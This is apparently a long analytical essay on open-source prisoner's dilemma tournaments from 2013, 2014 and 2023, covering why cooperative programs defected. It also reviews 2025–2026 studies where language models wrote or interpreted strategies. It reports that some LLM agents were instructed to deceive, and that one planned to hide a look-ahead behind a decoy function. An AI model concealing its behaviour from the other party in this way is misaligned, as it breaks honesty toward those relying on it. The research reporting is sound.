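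Cooperation in these matches was also fragile. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TwoFacedTit normally cooperated with each other, but in one tournament VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected in round 43 for no apparent reason, and in another TwoFacedTit did the same in round 50. Entrants suspected that small variations in running time were the cause. Both times, the retaliation that deters deliberate defection kept the two programs defecting against each other for the rest of the match.

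### Did the simulator matter in 2014?

The success of one entry, SimHatingTitForTat, suggests that repeated play helped more than the simulator did. It played tit-for-tat without running any simulations, and switched to permanent defection if its opponent ever departed from tit-for-tat. It had the second-highest average score in the first stage, behind only CheeseBot, and survived that stage in all 1,000 tournaments. DavidMonRoBot's author similarly thought that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well as DavidMonRoBot, because the bot's more elaborate code was mainly useful against opponents that didn't simulate, and only three of those had entered.

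The simulator mattered more in the last few rounds. DavidMonRoBot cooperated with SimHatingTitForTat for 99 rounds and defected in round 100, when SimHatingTitForTat could no longer respond. SimHatingTitForTat reached the third stage in only 5 tournaments.

Looking ahead also did some harm. In both pairs known to have failed, each program was simulating the other's future moves. SimpleTFTseer and DavidMonRoBot would have cooperated for at least 99 rounds if both had played tit-for-tat. A program that predicted a defection worth a few points sometimes reacted in a way that lost it about 200.

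### The 240-character contest

King announced his contest on LessWrong on 9 November 2023. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* gives the rules and scores. Each entry was a line of JavaScript that set the variable `r` to 1 to cooperate or 0 to defect. The entry received its own code and its opponent's, an identification number for each, the history of their match so far, and a function that could run any code as a contestant.

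The payoffs were the same as in 2013. Every match lasted a random number of games between 1 and 100, so no program knew which game would be the last. King divided each program's points by the number of games in the match, so short and long matches counted equally. Each program also played one match against itself.

Later entrants could read most of the earlier programs and write their own to suit them, because each person could submit three programs and keep at most one private. King organised the sequel in waves to remove this reason to wait until the last moment.

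#### A third of the entries never competed

King received 62 submissions and removed eight before play began, leaving 54. Each time a program failed during the tournament, he disqualified it and started again with the rest. He disqualified twelve more programs this way, leaving 42.

| Reason for removal | Programs |
|---|---|
| Author never sent the code | 1 |
| Interfered with variables outside the program | 7 |
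| Syntax error | 8 |
| Returned something other than 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Simulated a program that shut down the tournament | 1 |

At least two of the eight syntax errors removed programs that looked like conditional cooperators. Both were meant to cooperate with themselves and with any opponent that would cooperate with an always-cooperate program and defect against an always-defect one. They failed because they declared the variable `r`, which King's code had already declared, and JavaScript does not allow that twice in the same scope.

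The last program in the table fell into a trap set by another entrant. Programs could detect simulation because King's simulator differed slightly from the code that ran the real matches, and this entrant wrote one that shut down the whole tournament whenever it was simulated. Under the rules, the blame fell on whichever program had started the simulation, so the trap program stayed in and finished eleventh.

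This attrition matters for the failure rate because some kinds of program were more likely to drop out than others. A program that always defects needs only three characters of code (`r=0`) and will hardly ever crash. A program that tests its opponent needs much more code, and if it runs the opponent's code, the opponent can also make it fail. The 42 surviving programs therefore probably included a smaller share of conditional cooperators than the 62 submissions did.

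#### How often did the programs cooperate?

The 42 programs scored 59.5 points on average. Each would have scored 84 if all had always cooperated and 42 if all had always defected. Manifold gives these three figures but not the share of cooperative moves, which readers can work out from them.

As with the 2013 scores, each cooperative move adds 2 points to the combined total and each defection adds 1, so the average score per match is 1 plus the share of cooperative moves. The average here was 59.5 ÷ 42, or about 1.42, so programs cooperated on about 42% of moves, with every match weighted equally. The 2013 programs did not play themselves, and without self-play the share here would be between 40% and 43%, compared with at least 47% in 2013.

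It would be wrong to conclude that repetition made no difference, as the scores of the simplest programs show.

| Program | Score | Place out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 85.5 | 1 |
| Grim trigger (better of two) | 68.7 | 6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 66.2 | 10 |
| Always defects | 57.0 | 26 |
| Random, defects 50% of the time | 45.8 | 39 |
| Always cooperates | 42.3 | 42 |

Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Neither it nor tit-for-tat looks at the opponent's code, and both did better than always defecting. In 2013, by contrast, an always-defect program would have come second or close to it.

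This is because a defector can exploit tit-for-tat only once per match. In a match of *n* games, it gets 3 points from the first game and 1 from each of the others, an average of (*n* + 2)/*n* points per game. Cooperating would get it 2 points per game, so defecting scores higher only when *n* is 1. Averaged over all match lengths from 1 to 100, defecting gets about 1.1 points per game.

Defecting was still the better choice for a program that ignores its opponent. Judging from the scores, other programs cooperated with the always-cooperate program in about 49% of games and with the always-defect program in about 18%. That gap of 31 percentage points is a little wider than the 25 points in 2013, but it would have to reach 50 points for always cooperating to do as well as always defecting.

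#### How the winner tested its opponents

The winner, submitted by a user called Multicore, was the only program to score more than the 84 points that universal cooperation would have given everyone. Before each move, it simulated three moves by its opponent:

1. What will the opponent do now?
2. What will it do next, if I defect now?
3. What will it do after that, if I defect again?

If the answers were cooperate, defect, defect, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected, except that it always cooperated with itself. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger pass this test. An always-defect program fails at the first question, so the winner protected itself by defecting. An always-cooperate program fails at the second, so the winner exploited it.

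Two technical choices made the test work. The winner simulated its opponent playing against tit-for-tat rather than against the winner itself, which prevented an endless chain of simulations when the opponent was also simulating. It also contained a compressed copy of the code that King used to run real matches, so the trap program could not detect that it was in a simulation. All of this fit into 240 characters, which impressed the other entrants, one of whom had assumed it would take too much space.

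The test can reject programs that were written to cooperate. One entry repeated its previous move if the opponent had just cooperated, and switched to the other move if the opponent had defected. Two copies of it cooperate forever. But it goes back to cooperating after its opponent defects twice in a row, so it fails the winner's third question. Tracing the code shows that the winner then defects in every game while the other program alternates between cooperating and defecting. The winner averages 2 points per game, the same as it would from mutual cooperation, and the other program averages 0.5.

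This match would not count as a mutual defection, and the winner's score would not reveal that it had failed to cooperate with a cooperative program. More generally, the winner cooperated only when tit-for-tat would also have cooperated, except with its own copy or when a simulation crashed. The simulator helped the winner outscore tit-for-tat, but mainly by identifying when it could safely defect.

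#### Programs that favoured particular opponents

Some entrants used the identification numbers to pick out individual opponents. The program that came fourth cooperated with tit-for-tat, defected against the other 13 of the first 14 entries, and played grim trigger against everything submitted later. Its author had evidently read the public entries.

Other entrants wrote programs to help another program win. Entrants could bet on the result, so someone could choose a promising program, submit up to three others that cooperated only with it, and bet on it to win. A user called roma did this, explaining that it offered a better chance of profit than writing a good program. Filan, who came third, realised only afterwards that he should have used two of his three entries to support the one he wanted to win.

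Multicore found that these supporters accounted for most of the differences between the top few scores. The winner had four, including all three of roma's, and its author said this had not been arranged. The runner-up had two, both from its own author, and Filan's program had none. A supporter gives its favourite up to 3 points where another program might have got 1, so the winner's four supporters were worth up to 8 points. Without them it might well have scored less than 84, though Multicore calculated that the order of the top five would not have changed.

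Several other programs judged their opponents by the text of their code. One cooperated with any opponent whose code was longer than 15 characters. Another cooperated if the code contained the text `r = 1`. The fourth-placed program began with that text and then overwrote it, so it could defect while this opponent cooperated. Similarly, an always-defect program with a timer that didn't affect its moves scored 61, while the same program without the timer scored 57.

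None of these text tests or favoured-opponent rules is a serious attempt to cooperate with other cooperators, so the 42% figure is not a success rate for conditional cooperators. Multicore published a spreadsheet with the average result of every pairing, which would allow a proper count if combined with evidence of what each author intended. The code of tit-for-tat, the two grim triggers and the winner shows that all six pairs among them cooperate in every game. But these are the easiest cases, chosen because their behaviour is simple, so their success is weak evidence about the rest.

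### The sequel

King planned a second contest with stricter rules. Entrants would submit one private program in each of three rounds, and King would publish each round's programs before the next began. Programs could be up to 300 characters long and would no longer receive identification numbers. King also asked entrants not to form secret alliances. A program that crashed would get 0 points for that game and its opponent would get 3, but it would no longer be disqualified from the whole contest.

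When the first round opened for submissions, King remarked that there seemed to be fewer competitors than before. The new simulator was very slow. Multicore tried the contest code on about 1,200 pairings of old programs and got through only 200 in an hour. Simulations of even simple programs regularly failed to finish within 200 milliseconds, which made the simulator unreliable.

The contest seems never to have been finished. Manifold lists its betting market as unresolved and gives no scores for any round.

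### What the three contests can and cannot separate

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games per match | 1 | 100, known in advance | 1 to 100, unknown |
| Opponent's code visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulator supplied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programs that competed | 21 | 11 | 42 |
| Scoring | Total points | Repeated elimination | Total points |
| Cooperative moves | At least 47% | Not reported | About 42% |
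| Pairs of conditional cooperators that mostly cooperated | 0 to 3 of 10 | 20 to 25 of 27 | Not counted |

Both later contests added repetition and a simulator together, so comparing either contest with 2013 cannot show which addition made the difference. Comparing programs within a single contest gives better evidence, because they all faced nearly the same opponents. Tit-for-tat's 9-point lead over always defecting in 2023 must come from repetition, because tit-for-tat did not use the simulator. SimHatingTitForTat's strong first stage in 2014 also suggests that repetition helped. No contest supplied a simulator for one-shot play, where it might be more useful because programs have no history to respond to.

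The effect of hiding the source code is just as hard to isolate. Hiding it in 2014 ruled out copy-matching and text tests, and might explain part of that year's success even if repetition contributed nothing. The 2023 programs could read each other's code, and several used it to deceive or to favour particular opponents, but a betting market also rewarded such tricks.

The mix of programs may matter most. Eight of the 11 programs in 2014 were conditional cooperators, and only one always defected. Many entrants had expected the organiser to add simple sample programs, but he didn't. In 2023 the field included many programs that ignored their opponents' moves or were submitted as jokes. Conditional cooperators could have cooperated with each other equally often in both years, and the overall share of cooperation could still have been very different.

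Scoring also had opposing effects on observed cooperation. Elimination gave TatForTit a reason to give up 2 points to make a rival lose 7, which should have made cooperation rarer in 2014. It also removed the programs that cooperated least, so the later stages looked more cooperative than the full field. The pair counts above mostly avoid the second effect because they include all eight programs, whether or not they survived the first stage.

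## Why did programs meant to cooperate end up defecting?

Entrants and readers explained about a dozen of the failures in these contests in enough detail to trace what happened. Some were plain bugs. More often both programs worked as intended, but one programmer had assumed something about opponents that was true of their own program but not of the other. Several of these assumptions came from code written to handle some other kind of opponent, such as programs that always cooperate.

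### Faulty code

In 2013 nshepperd's program crashed against every opponent that ran other code in the ordinary way, with Scheme's `eval` command, which runs text as a program. `eval` needs a namespace, a list of what names such as `+` refer to. In Racket, the version of Scheme that Mennen used, `eval` uses the standard namespace automatically when typed into the interactive window. Inside a saved file it starts with a nearly empty one, so even `(eval '(+ 1 1))` fails because `+` is undefined. Entrants noticed this before the deadline, and Mennen told them to assume that `eval` would work normally.

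Nshepperd's program gave the opponents it simulated a substitute for `eval`. As nshepperd explained in the comments on *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the substitute did not supply the standard namespace when an opponent failed to name one. The match with selbram's program would have gone like this:

1. Nshepperd's program starts to simulate selbram's.
2. Selbram's program is a mimic, so it calls `eval` to simulate its own opponent.
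3. The substitute fails, and nshepperd's whole program stops with an error.
4. Nshepperd gets 0 points, where a plain defection would have earned 1.

The example program that Mennen published with the rules also calls `eval` without specifying a namespace, so one trial match against it should have exposed the fault. Mennen apologised for not testing the setup more thoroughly. Nshepperd suggested that the organiser publish the match-running code in advance next time.

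HonoreDB's program had portability bugs, and HonoreDB hastily cut parts of it, with no time to add what HonoreDB called obvious safeguards. For example, it had no timer, so Quinn's nine-second sleep made it time out. Another entrant knowingly submitted a program that defected against itself.

The fault can also lie with the organiser. The perverse test program that beat a sample mimic 500–0 before the 2014 contest was supposed to predict its opponent's move and play the opposite. Another participant worked out what happened:

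1. The test program simulates the sample mimic playing against a simpler mimic, with a limit of 10 milliseconds.
2. Inside that simulation, the sample mimic simulates two simple mimics playing each other, also with a limit of 10 milliseconds. Two simple mimics never finish.
3. The outer limit started first, so it expires first and sends a signal to stop. The inner timer catches the signal and stops only the inner simulation.
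4. The sample mimic treats this as an ordinary timeout and cooperates. The outer simulation then finishes as if it had been on time.
5. The test program sees cooperation and defects.

The test program's code did not match its description either. According to its comments, it simulated the opponent against itself and defected if time ran out, but it actually simulated the opponent against a simple mimic and cooperated if time ran out. This calls for some caution about the 2013 cases below, most of which rely on authors' descriptions of their programs.

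### Tests that other cooperators fail

Selbram's mimic checked whether its opponent could reproduce its own code. HonoreDB, who guessed what the check was for, pointed out that the first copy a mimic makes of itself usually differs from the file its author wrote. The copy behaves the same way, and each later copy is identical to the one before. A check for an exact match would therefore reject a good mimic because of how its author had written the first version.

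So8res's mimics would have done even worse, because their counters made every copy different from the one before.

A more lenient check would not have saved these matches. Selbram also wanted to defect against always-cooperate programs, and So8res's design ends in one. Suppose selbram's program meets one of these mimics:

1. At counter 0, the mimic always cooperates. Selbram's program defects against it, as selbram intended.
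2. At counter 1, the mimic simulates selbram's program playing against the counter-0 version, sees a defection, and defects.
3. Selbram's program simulates the counter-1 version, sees it defect, and defects too.
4. At counter 2, the mimic simulates selbram's program playing against the counter-1 version, sees a defection, and defects.

The same thing happens at every higher number, so both programs defect wherever the counter starts. Selbram's attempt to take an extra point from always-cooperate programs was enough to prevent cooperation with a family of conditional cooperators.

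An early version of nshepperd's program cooperated only if the opponent would return cooperation and would also defect against an always-defect program. The second condition let it exploit always-cooperate programs, but nshepperd realised that other entrants' tests would then count it as a defector, and sensibly removed the condition. The program later crashed for an unrelated reason.

After the contest, a commenter used the same chain of steps to show that PrudentBot, the proof-searching program that also defects against always-cooperate programs, defects against So8res's mimics at every counter value. But PrudentBot can cooperate with the mimic that Cooper and colleagues describe, which ends the regress by cooperating with a small probability. Every level of that simulation runs the same program, so there is no always-cooperate program at the bottom for PrudentBot to defect against. Two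 people who agree to write "a mimic" could therefore get different results against the same opponent if they stop the regress in different ways.

Caa's program used an odder test. By BloodyShrimp's reading, it first checked whether the opponent would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If so, it played whatever move the opponent would make against a program that always defects. It therefore defected against opponents that cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, but cooperated with opponents that cooperated with everybody. BloodyShrimp, whose own program lost a chance to cooperate this way, called the rule confused, and Caa never explained it.

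Other tests depended on how the opponent's author wrote code. Before the deadline, one entrant warned the others that a program had a chance of cooperation only if its main decision was a condition followed immediately by cooperation. When questioned, the entrant agreed that this requirement was arbitrary. In Oesterheld's example of two copy-matching programs, Program A has this form, but Program B doesn't because its author happened to write the defecting branch first. The entrant later decided simulation was the better idea.

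### BloodyShrimp's trap

BloodyShrimp's trap for mimics that changed length could lead to one-sided or mutual defection. The steps below are inferred from BloodyShrimp's short description, not from running the code.

The program recorded the size of its opponent's code and passed this number to the copy of itself that it used in simulations, so the copy could detect a change.

So8res had advised entrants to start their counters at a random number. An author who did this might write `(+ 3 (random 1000))` in the original program, while each copy would contain only a plain number such as 412, making the original longer than its copies.

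When BloodyShrimp's program chooses its move, it records the size of the original mimic and then simulates it. The simulated mimic generates a shorter copy of itself and runs BloodyShrimp's program on that copy. Because the size has changed, BloodyShrimp's program defects in the simulation. The simulated mimic copies that defection, and BloodyShrimp's program copies the simulated mimic, so its real move is also to defect.

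When the mimic chooses its move, it runs BloodyShrimp's program on a short copy from the start. BloodyShrimp's program records the short size, and because later copies are the same size, the trap is never triggered. The simulation ends in cooperation, so the mimic cooperates in the real game. BloodyShrimp gets 3 points and the mimic's author gets 0.

This works only if the size changes once. If a later copy is a different size again, the trap also fires while the mimic is choosing its move, and both programs defect. BloodyShrimp accepted that the trap had caused some of the program's mutual defections, but said it had also caused many of its successful exploits.

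Most of the programs that BloodyShrimp's program exploited used simple tests, like the example in Mennen's rules. When BloodyShrimp's program simulates the example program, the example runs BloodyShrimp's copy against an always-cooperate program. The always-cooperate program differs in size from the example, which triggers the trap, and BloodyShrimp's program defects. When the example makes its own choice, BloodyShrimp's program has no earlier size to compare, so it cooperates with the always-cooperate program and passes the test. The example was exploited even though it is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with a copy of itself and would defect against an always-defect program.

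BloodyShrimp had thought of the trap in the first few days but considered it too risky until So8res published instructions for writing mimics. The instructions made it likely that many mimics would change size in the same way. Public advice on how to cooperate can help authors make compatible programs, but an exploiter can also use it to predict what those programs will do.

### The last round in 2014

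SimpleTFTseer and DavidMonRoBot fell into mutual defection almost at once because they had different rules for the last round.

SimpleTFTseer defects if either player has ever defected. If neither has, it cooperates in round 100 without running a simulation. In every earlier round, it simulates what its opponent would do in round 100 if both cooperated until then, and makes that move in the current round.

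DavidMonRoBot first tests whether its opponent runs simulations by pairing it with a program that never finishes. An opponent that simulates this program gets stuck, while one that doesn't simulate answers immediately. DavidMonRoBot then plays tit-for-tat against programs that simulate. Against the others, it looks a few rounds ahead and picks whatever scores highest.

Before the first move, SimpleTFTseer simulates round 100:

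1. Both programs have cooperated for 99 rounds in this imagined match.
2. DavidMonRoBot tests SimpleTFTseer. Because it is round 100, SimpleTFTseer answers immediately, so DavidMonRoBot classifies it as a program that doesn't simulate.
3. DavidMonRoBot looks ahead. SimpleTFTseer is going to cooperate and there are no more rounds, so defecting earns 5 points instead of 3.
4. DavidMonRoBot defects.

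SimpleTFTseer copies that defection into round 1. The real match then follows from the two sets of rules:

| Round | SimpleTFTseer | DavidMonRoBot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, because it predicts a defection in round 100 | Cooperates, because SimpleTFTseer is simulating and tit-for-tat starts by cooperating | 5–0 |
| 2 | Defects, because there has been a defection | Defects in reply | 1–1 |
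| 3 to 100 | Defects for the same reason | Defects | 1–1 each round |

The final score under these rules is 104–99. If SimpleTFTseer had ignored its prediction that DavidMonRoBot would defect in round 100, the score would have been 297–302, so trying to avoid a 3-point loss lowered its own score by 193 points.

SimpleTFTseer predicted a defection that its own rule caused. It looked exploitable in round 100 only because it had stopped simulating by then. It was still simulating in round 1, so DavidMonRoBot was not going to exploit it then.

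Defecting in response to a planned defection can make sense as a deterrent, but it deters only opponents that detect it in time. DavidMonRoBot looked only a few rounds ahead, and only against programs it had classified as not simulating. The look-ahead program described earlier doesn't check for a planned defection until round 98, which limits the damage to the last three rounds. SimpleTFTseer checked from the beginning, which put the whole match at risk.

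Philh, who wrote DavidMonRoBot, worked out most of this from the results. Philh had considered defecting against every opponent in the last round, but decided not to because programs that simulated might anticipate it. The rule for non-simulating opponents seemed safe, and it was safe against SimHatingTitForTat.

The other failed pair is harder to explain. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected first against TatForTit, and its 104–99 score means it did so in round 1. Both programs choose their moves by simulating the other one round ahead, so each simulation can start another, and the chain may run for many rounds. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defects if a simulation fails to finish. A timeout would explain the first defection, and the bot's rule of never forgiving a defection would explain the rest, but nobody in the discussion confirmed this.

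VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot gained 2 points by defecting against TwoFacedTit in round 43 of one tournament, but both programs then defected for the next 57 rounds, and each lost 114 points as a result.

### Preparing for the wrong opponents

If the programs in the 2013 pool had been as sophisticated as selbram and BloodyShrimp expected, selbram's check would have rejected mainly programs that weren't worth cooperating with. It would still have failed with mimics like So8res's. BloodyShrimp's trap would have caught more mimics and fewer simple testers.

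In 2014 philh made the opposite mistake by preparing for the organiser's simple sample programs, which never took part. DavidMonRoBot's code for exploiting such programs gained little and caused the disaster with SimpleTFTseer.

A wrong guess about the pool affects which special cases an author includes, though it doesn't by itself make a program defect. An author who expects many weak opponents may see little downside to a rule that exploits them. The rule hurts the program when a conditional cooperator uses the same behaviour to decide whether to cooperate. This happened with selbram's defection against always-cooperate programs and with DavidMonRoBot's last-round defection. Both authors could have made their programs more compatible by giving up a few points elsewhere.

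Testing a program against likely opponents can help if they are chosen well. One 2013 entrant, Illano, rebuilt many of the strategies under discussion in Python and ran a private contest. A program that always cooperated did fairly well, because many of the proposed programs tested how their opponents treated such a program. Illano submitted it, partly because the more complex programs were too difficult to write in Scheme. But the discussion was a biased guide to the real pool. Another reader, responding to a similar plan, questioned why people designing programs to exploit others would describe them in public.

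### What self-play could not reveal

Testing a program against its own copy would not have revealed most of these failures. The copy reproduces its code in the same way, follows the same rule in the last round and calls `eval` in the same style, so it is likely to fit whatever the author assumed about opponents.

Nshepperd's case is probably an example. Before the deadline, an entrant who was almost certainly nshepperd posted code for testing programs against each other, which specified the namespace in every `eval` call. If nshepperd's program did the same, its copy would never have triggered the crash, but an opponent written in the style of Mennen's example would have.

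The organiser's self-play results show that SimpleTFTseer and DavidMonRoBot each cooperate with a copy of themselves. SimpleTFTseer predicts that its copy will cooperate in round 100, so it cooperates in round 1. DavidMonRoBot's copy is still running simulations in round 100, so neither copy tries to exploit the other. Both programs in each pair that failed to cooperate did cooperate with their own copies. CheeseBot's author said that cooperation with a copy had been one of his main tests, and guessed from the results that many other entrants had designed or tested for it too.

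BloodyShrimp's program tried to recognise copies of itself, apparently by searching the opponent's code for the word `LightninRoy`. After the contest, BloodyShrimp advised future entrants to include the word in their own programs. With a special case like this, a successful match against a copy gives the author no information about how the program treats other opponents.

Sniffnoy planned a program, never finished, that would treat some features of Scheme as defections because they were hard to analyse. The program might need some of those features itself, but Sniffnoy expected it to cooperate with its copy anyway because they would be in a part of the code that it never examined. Sniffnoy realised, though, that other authors would probably need the same features, and their programs would face undeserved defections. BloodyShrimp later objected similarly that treating unfamiliar code as hostile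 would cause too many mutual defections in a pool of mimics.

The table sorts the known cases. "Incompatible designs" means that both programs worked as intended, and "exploit" means that one author was trying to gain at the other's expense. The last column gives the likely result of a match between two copies of the same program. This is mostly an inference for the 2013 programs.

| Program or pair | Cause of failure | Type | Visible in self-play? |
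|---|---|---|---|
| nshepperd (2013) | Crashed when a simulated opponent called `eval` | Error | Probably not |
| Unnamed entry (2013) | Cooperated with a defector and defected against itself | Error | Yes, and the author saw it |
| HonoreDB and Quinn (2013) | No timer to cut off Quinn's sleep | Error and exploit | No |
| Sample mimic and test program (2014) | Contest timer stopped the wrong simulation | Organiser's error | Unknown |
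| Two disqualified entries (2023) | Declared a variable that already existed | Error | Yes, if run in the contest's code |
| selbram and other mimics (2013) | Check on copied code, and defection against always-cooperate programs | Incompatible designs | No |
| caa and BloodyShrimp (2013) | Test that penalised conditional cooperation | Unclear | Unknown |
| BloodyShrimp and simple testers (2013) | Trap for code that changed size | Exploit | No |
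| SimpleTFTseer and DavidMonRoBot (2014) | Different rules for the last round | Incompatible designs | No |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TatForTit (2014) | Possibly a chain of simulations that ran out of time | Probably incompatible designs | No |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TwoFacedTit (2014) | Possibly a brief delay, then permanent retaliation | Probably a timing error | Only by chance |
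| 2023 winner and an entry that switched moves after a defection | Entry was too forgiving to pass the winner's test | Exploit | No |

Some of these failures could be labeled as either incompatible designs or exploits. DavidMonRoBot tried to exploit a program it had misclassified, and selbram hoped to exploit always-cooperate programs.

These known cases are not a random sample of failures, so the number of rows of each type is little guide to how common that type is. A crash is obvious in the results, and the program's author can usually explain it. An incompatibility is harder to trace, because somebody has to understand two programs and care enough about one match to work through it. Authors who took part in the discussion are also over-represented. LEmma's and skepsci's programs also did badly in 2013, but nobody in the thread explained why.

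## What happens when language models write or interpret the strategies?

In the human contests, a program could examine its opponent only by running it or by searching its text for patterns. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a program or a plain description of a strategy and predict what it will do. It can also write the program, so a researcher can tell it what to aim for instead of guessing the author's goal afterwards.

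Since 2025, researchers have had language models write programs and interpret written strategies, and mutual defection was uncommon. It occurred in 1 of 21 pairs when a model interpreted the strategies and in at most 2 of 10 when a model wrote the programs. But within each pair, the same model wrote both programs or decided both players' moves. Separate authors using separate models would probably fail to cooperate more often.

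### Programs written by one model

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of AI agents write Python programs for a 10-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the 2014 contest. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, an openly available model, but their instructions differed. Cooperative agents had to maximise their score as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead. Self-interested agents had to score as much as possible.

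Each agent wrote a plan in words and then turned it into a program. The program received both players' current code and the history of the match. Afterwards, each agent saw the opponent's code and the results, and wrote a new program. There were ten runs, each with ten of these rewriting rounds.

Instructing two agents to cooperate largely settles whether both aimed at cooperation, but their programs may not do what they planned. In a second game, about collecting coins, one deceptive agent planned to hide a one-move look-ahead behind a decoy function with a harmless name. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print both the plan and the program, which doesn't contain the decoy.

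Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how often cooperative pairs failed to cooperate. They chart the average payoffs without listing them, and say that all three types of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents, who lost a moderate amount to the other two types. Even exact payoffs would leave the cooperation rate uncertain. Per round, the two players average 3 points if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one defects and 1 if both defect. An average of 2.5 could therefore mean one-sided defection in every round, or mutual cooperation in three-quarters of the rounds and mutual defection in the rest.

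Only the first of the ten rewriting rounds involves independently written programs, because from the second round on each author has read the opponent's previous program. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the later programs and judged only 9.9% of them to be independent of the opponent's last program. It was mainly cooperative agents that copied parts of their opponent's code, which strangers entering a contest can't do. Ten runs of ten rounds give 100 matches between cooperative agents, but only ten of those are between independently written programs.

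The programs also inspected the opponent's code much less after the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat.

### Ten pairs written apart

A smaller experiment in the appendix is closer to the case of two strangers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the two programs in each of ten pairs separately, with no coordination, and each pair played 20 rounds. The programs were meant to follow a looser form of copy-matching, cooperating with programs that seemed similar even if the text was not identical. They could not call a language model while running, so they had to check for similarity with ordinary tools such as keyword searches.

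They cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

Those two figures limit how many matches can have failed. Ten matches of 20 rounds contain 400 moves, of which 58 were defections. A match in which both programs defected in most rounds has at least 22 defections, so there can have been at most 2 such matches. The mutual defection rate is therefore between 0% and 20%, a range calculated here and not reported in the study. Cooperation broke down only once. The other defections came either after that breakdown or in pairs that had not yet started to cooperate.

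Strict copy-matchers would almost certainly have done much worse, but it isn't clear that the similarity tests produced the cooperation. The programs were written independently but from the same instructions, which suggested what to look for in the opponent's code, recommended starting cooperatively, and offered tit-for-tat as a fallback if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that both fall back on tit-for-tat will cooperate even if neither can interpret the other's code.

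### How well can models read a strategy?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested 12 models on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 88.0%, on code in which meaningless labels replaced revealing class names. It still scored 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. The test dates from 2025 and newer models have since overtaken o4-mini, so the 88% score should not be taken as a measure of what current models can do.

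As a rough calculation, suppose two conditional cooperators meet once. Each consults a model that is right 88% of the time, and defects if the model wrongly predicts defection. If the errors are independent, both programs cooperate 77% of the time, exactly one defects 21% of the time, and both defect 1.4% of the time. Misreadings in a one-shot game would therefore lead mostly to one-sided defection, which the mutual defection rate doesn't count. In repeated play, the program that cooperated might retaliate, turning one-sided defection into mutual defection.

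The calculation is only an illustration, because two programs that consult the same model may make the same mistakes. The test question is also easier than the one a conditional cooperator faces, since an opponent that always cooperates never reacts to the other program.

Models were significantly worse at reading programs that use randomness. That is awkward for the mimic that relies on a small chance of cooperating.

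### Strategies in plain language

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) drops the program altogether. He argues that a practical contestant today would send the opponent's code to an AI and act on its summary, so contestants might as well submit a description of their strategy.

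In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Here the dictator either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and works out which choice the dictator's text implies. Each pair of texts is used in two games, with the roles reversed in the second.

Over the two meetings, the payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, so mutual taking can count as mutual defection. Glass measures the payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Two players who share get 6.87 each, and two who take get 4.11 each. If only one shares, the taker gets 7.55 and the sharer 3.43. The temptation to take is weak, because taking adds only 0.68 to a player's own score, while sharing adds 3.43 to the other's. Authors therefore had less reason to write suspicious texts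 than the 2013 contestants did.

Glass reports a tournament of nine texts totaling about 500 words. The names below are his, and the last column comes from his table of decisions.

| Text | Rule | Takes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with this text | Selfish |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish texts and from overly generous ones | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish |
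| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with conditional cooperators, and give doubtful cases the benefit | Generous, Selfish |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with texts that aim at some kind of cooperation | Selfish |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other text would share with each other | Selfish |
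| Intelligence | Share if the other's choice depends in a non-trivial way on whom it faces | Generous, Selfish |
| Generous | Always share | Nobody |
| Selfish | Always take | Everybody |

Every text except Selfish shares with its own copy. Generous shares unconditionally, which leaves seven texts that qualify as conditional cooperators by the self-play test. The counts below are calculated from the same decisions and do not appear in Glass.

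| Texts counted | Pairs | Both share | One-sided | Both take | Mutual defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except Selfish | 28 | 19 | 8 | 1 | 4% |
| The seven conditional cooperators | 21 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| The seven without Cooperation coalition and Chivalry | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

No decision was malformed, so there are no crashes to exclude. None of the texts was a copy-matcher, and a rule against collusion barred secret signals between them.

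### A quarrel over a third party

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other, which follows from a correct reading of both texts. Cooperation coalition takes from players who share unconditionally, on the grounds that they help selfish players survive. Chivalry treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from Cooperation coalition. Cooperation coalition classes any text that won't share with it as selfish, so it also takes from Chivalry.

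Both texts reward cooperators and punish selfish players. They disagree only about how to treat a player who always shares, and no such player is in this match. In 2013, selbram's program failed over the same kind of opponent, but selbram wanted the extra point, whereas both authors here could defend their rules on moral grounds. Glass suggests that contact between two civilisations might fail in the same way.

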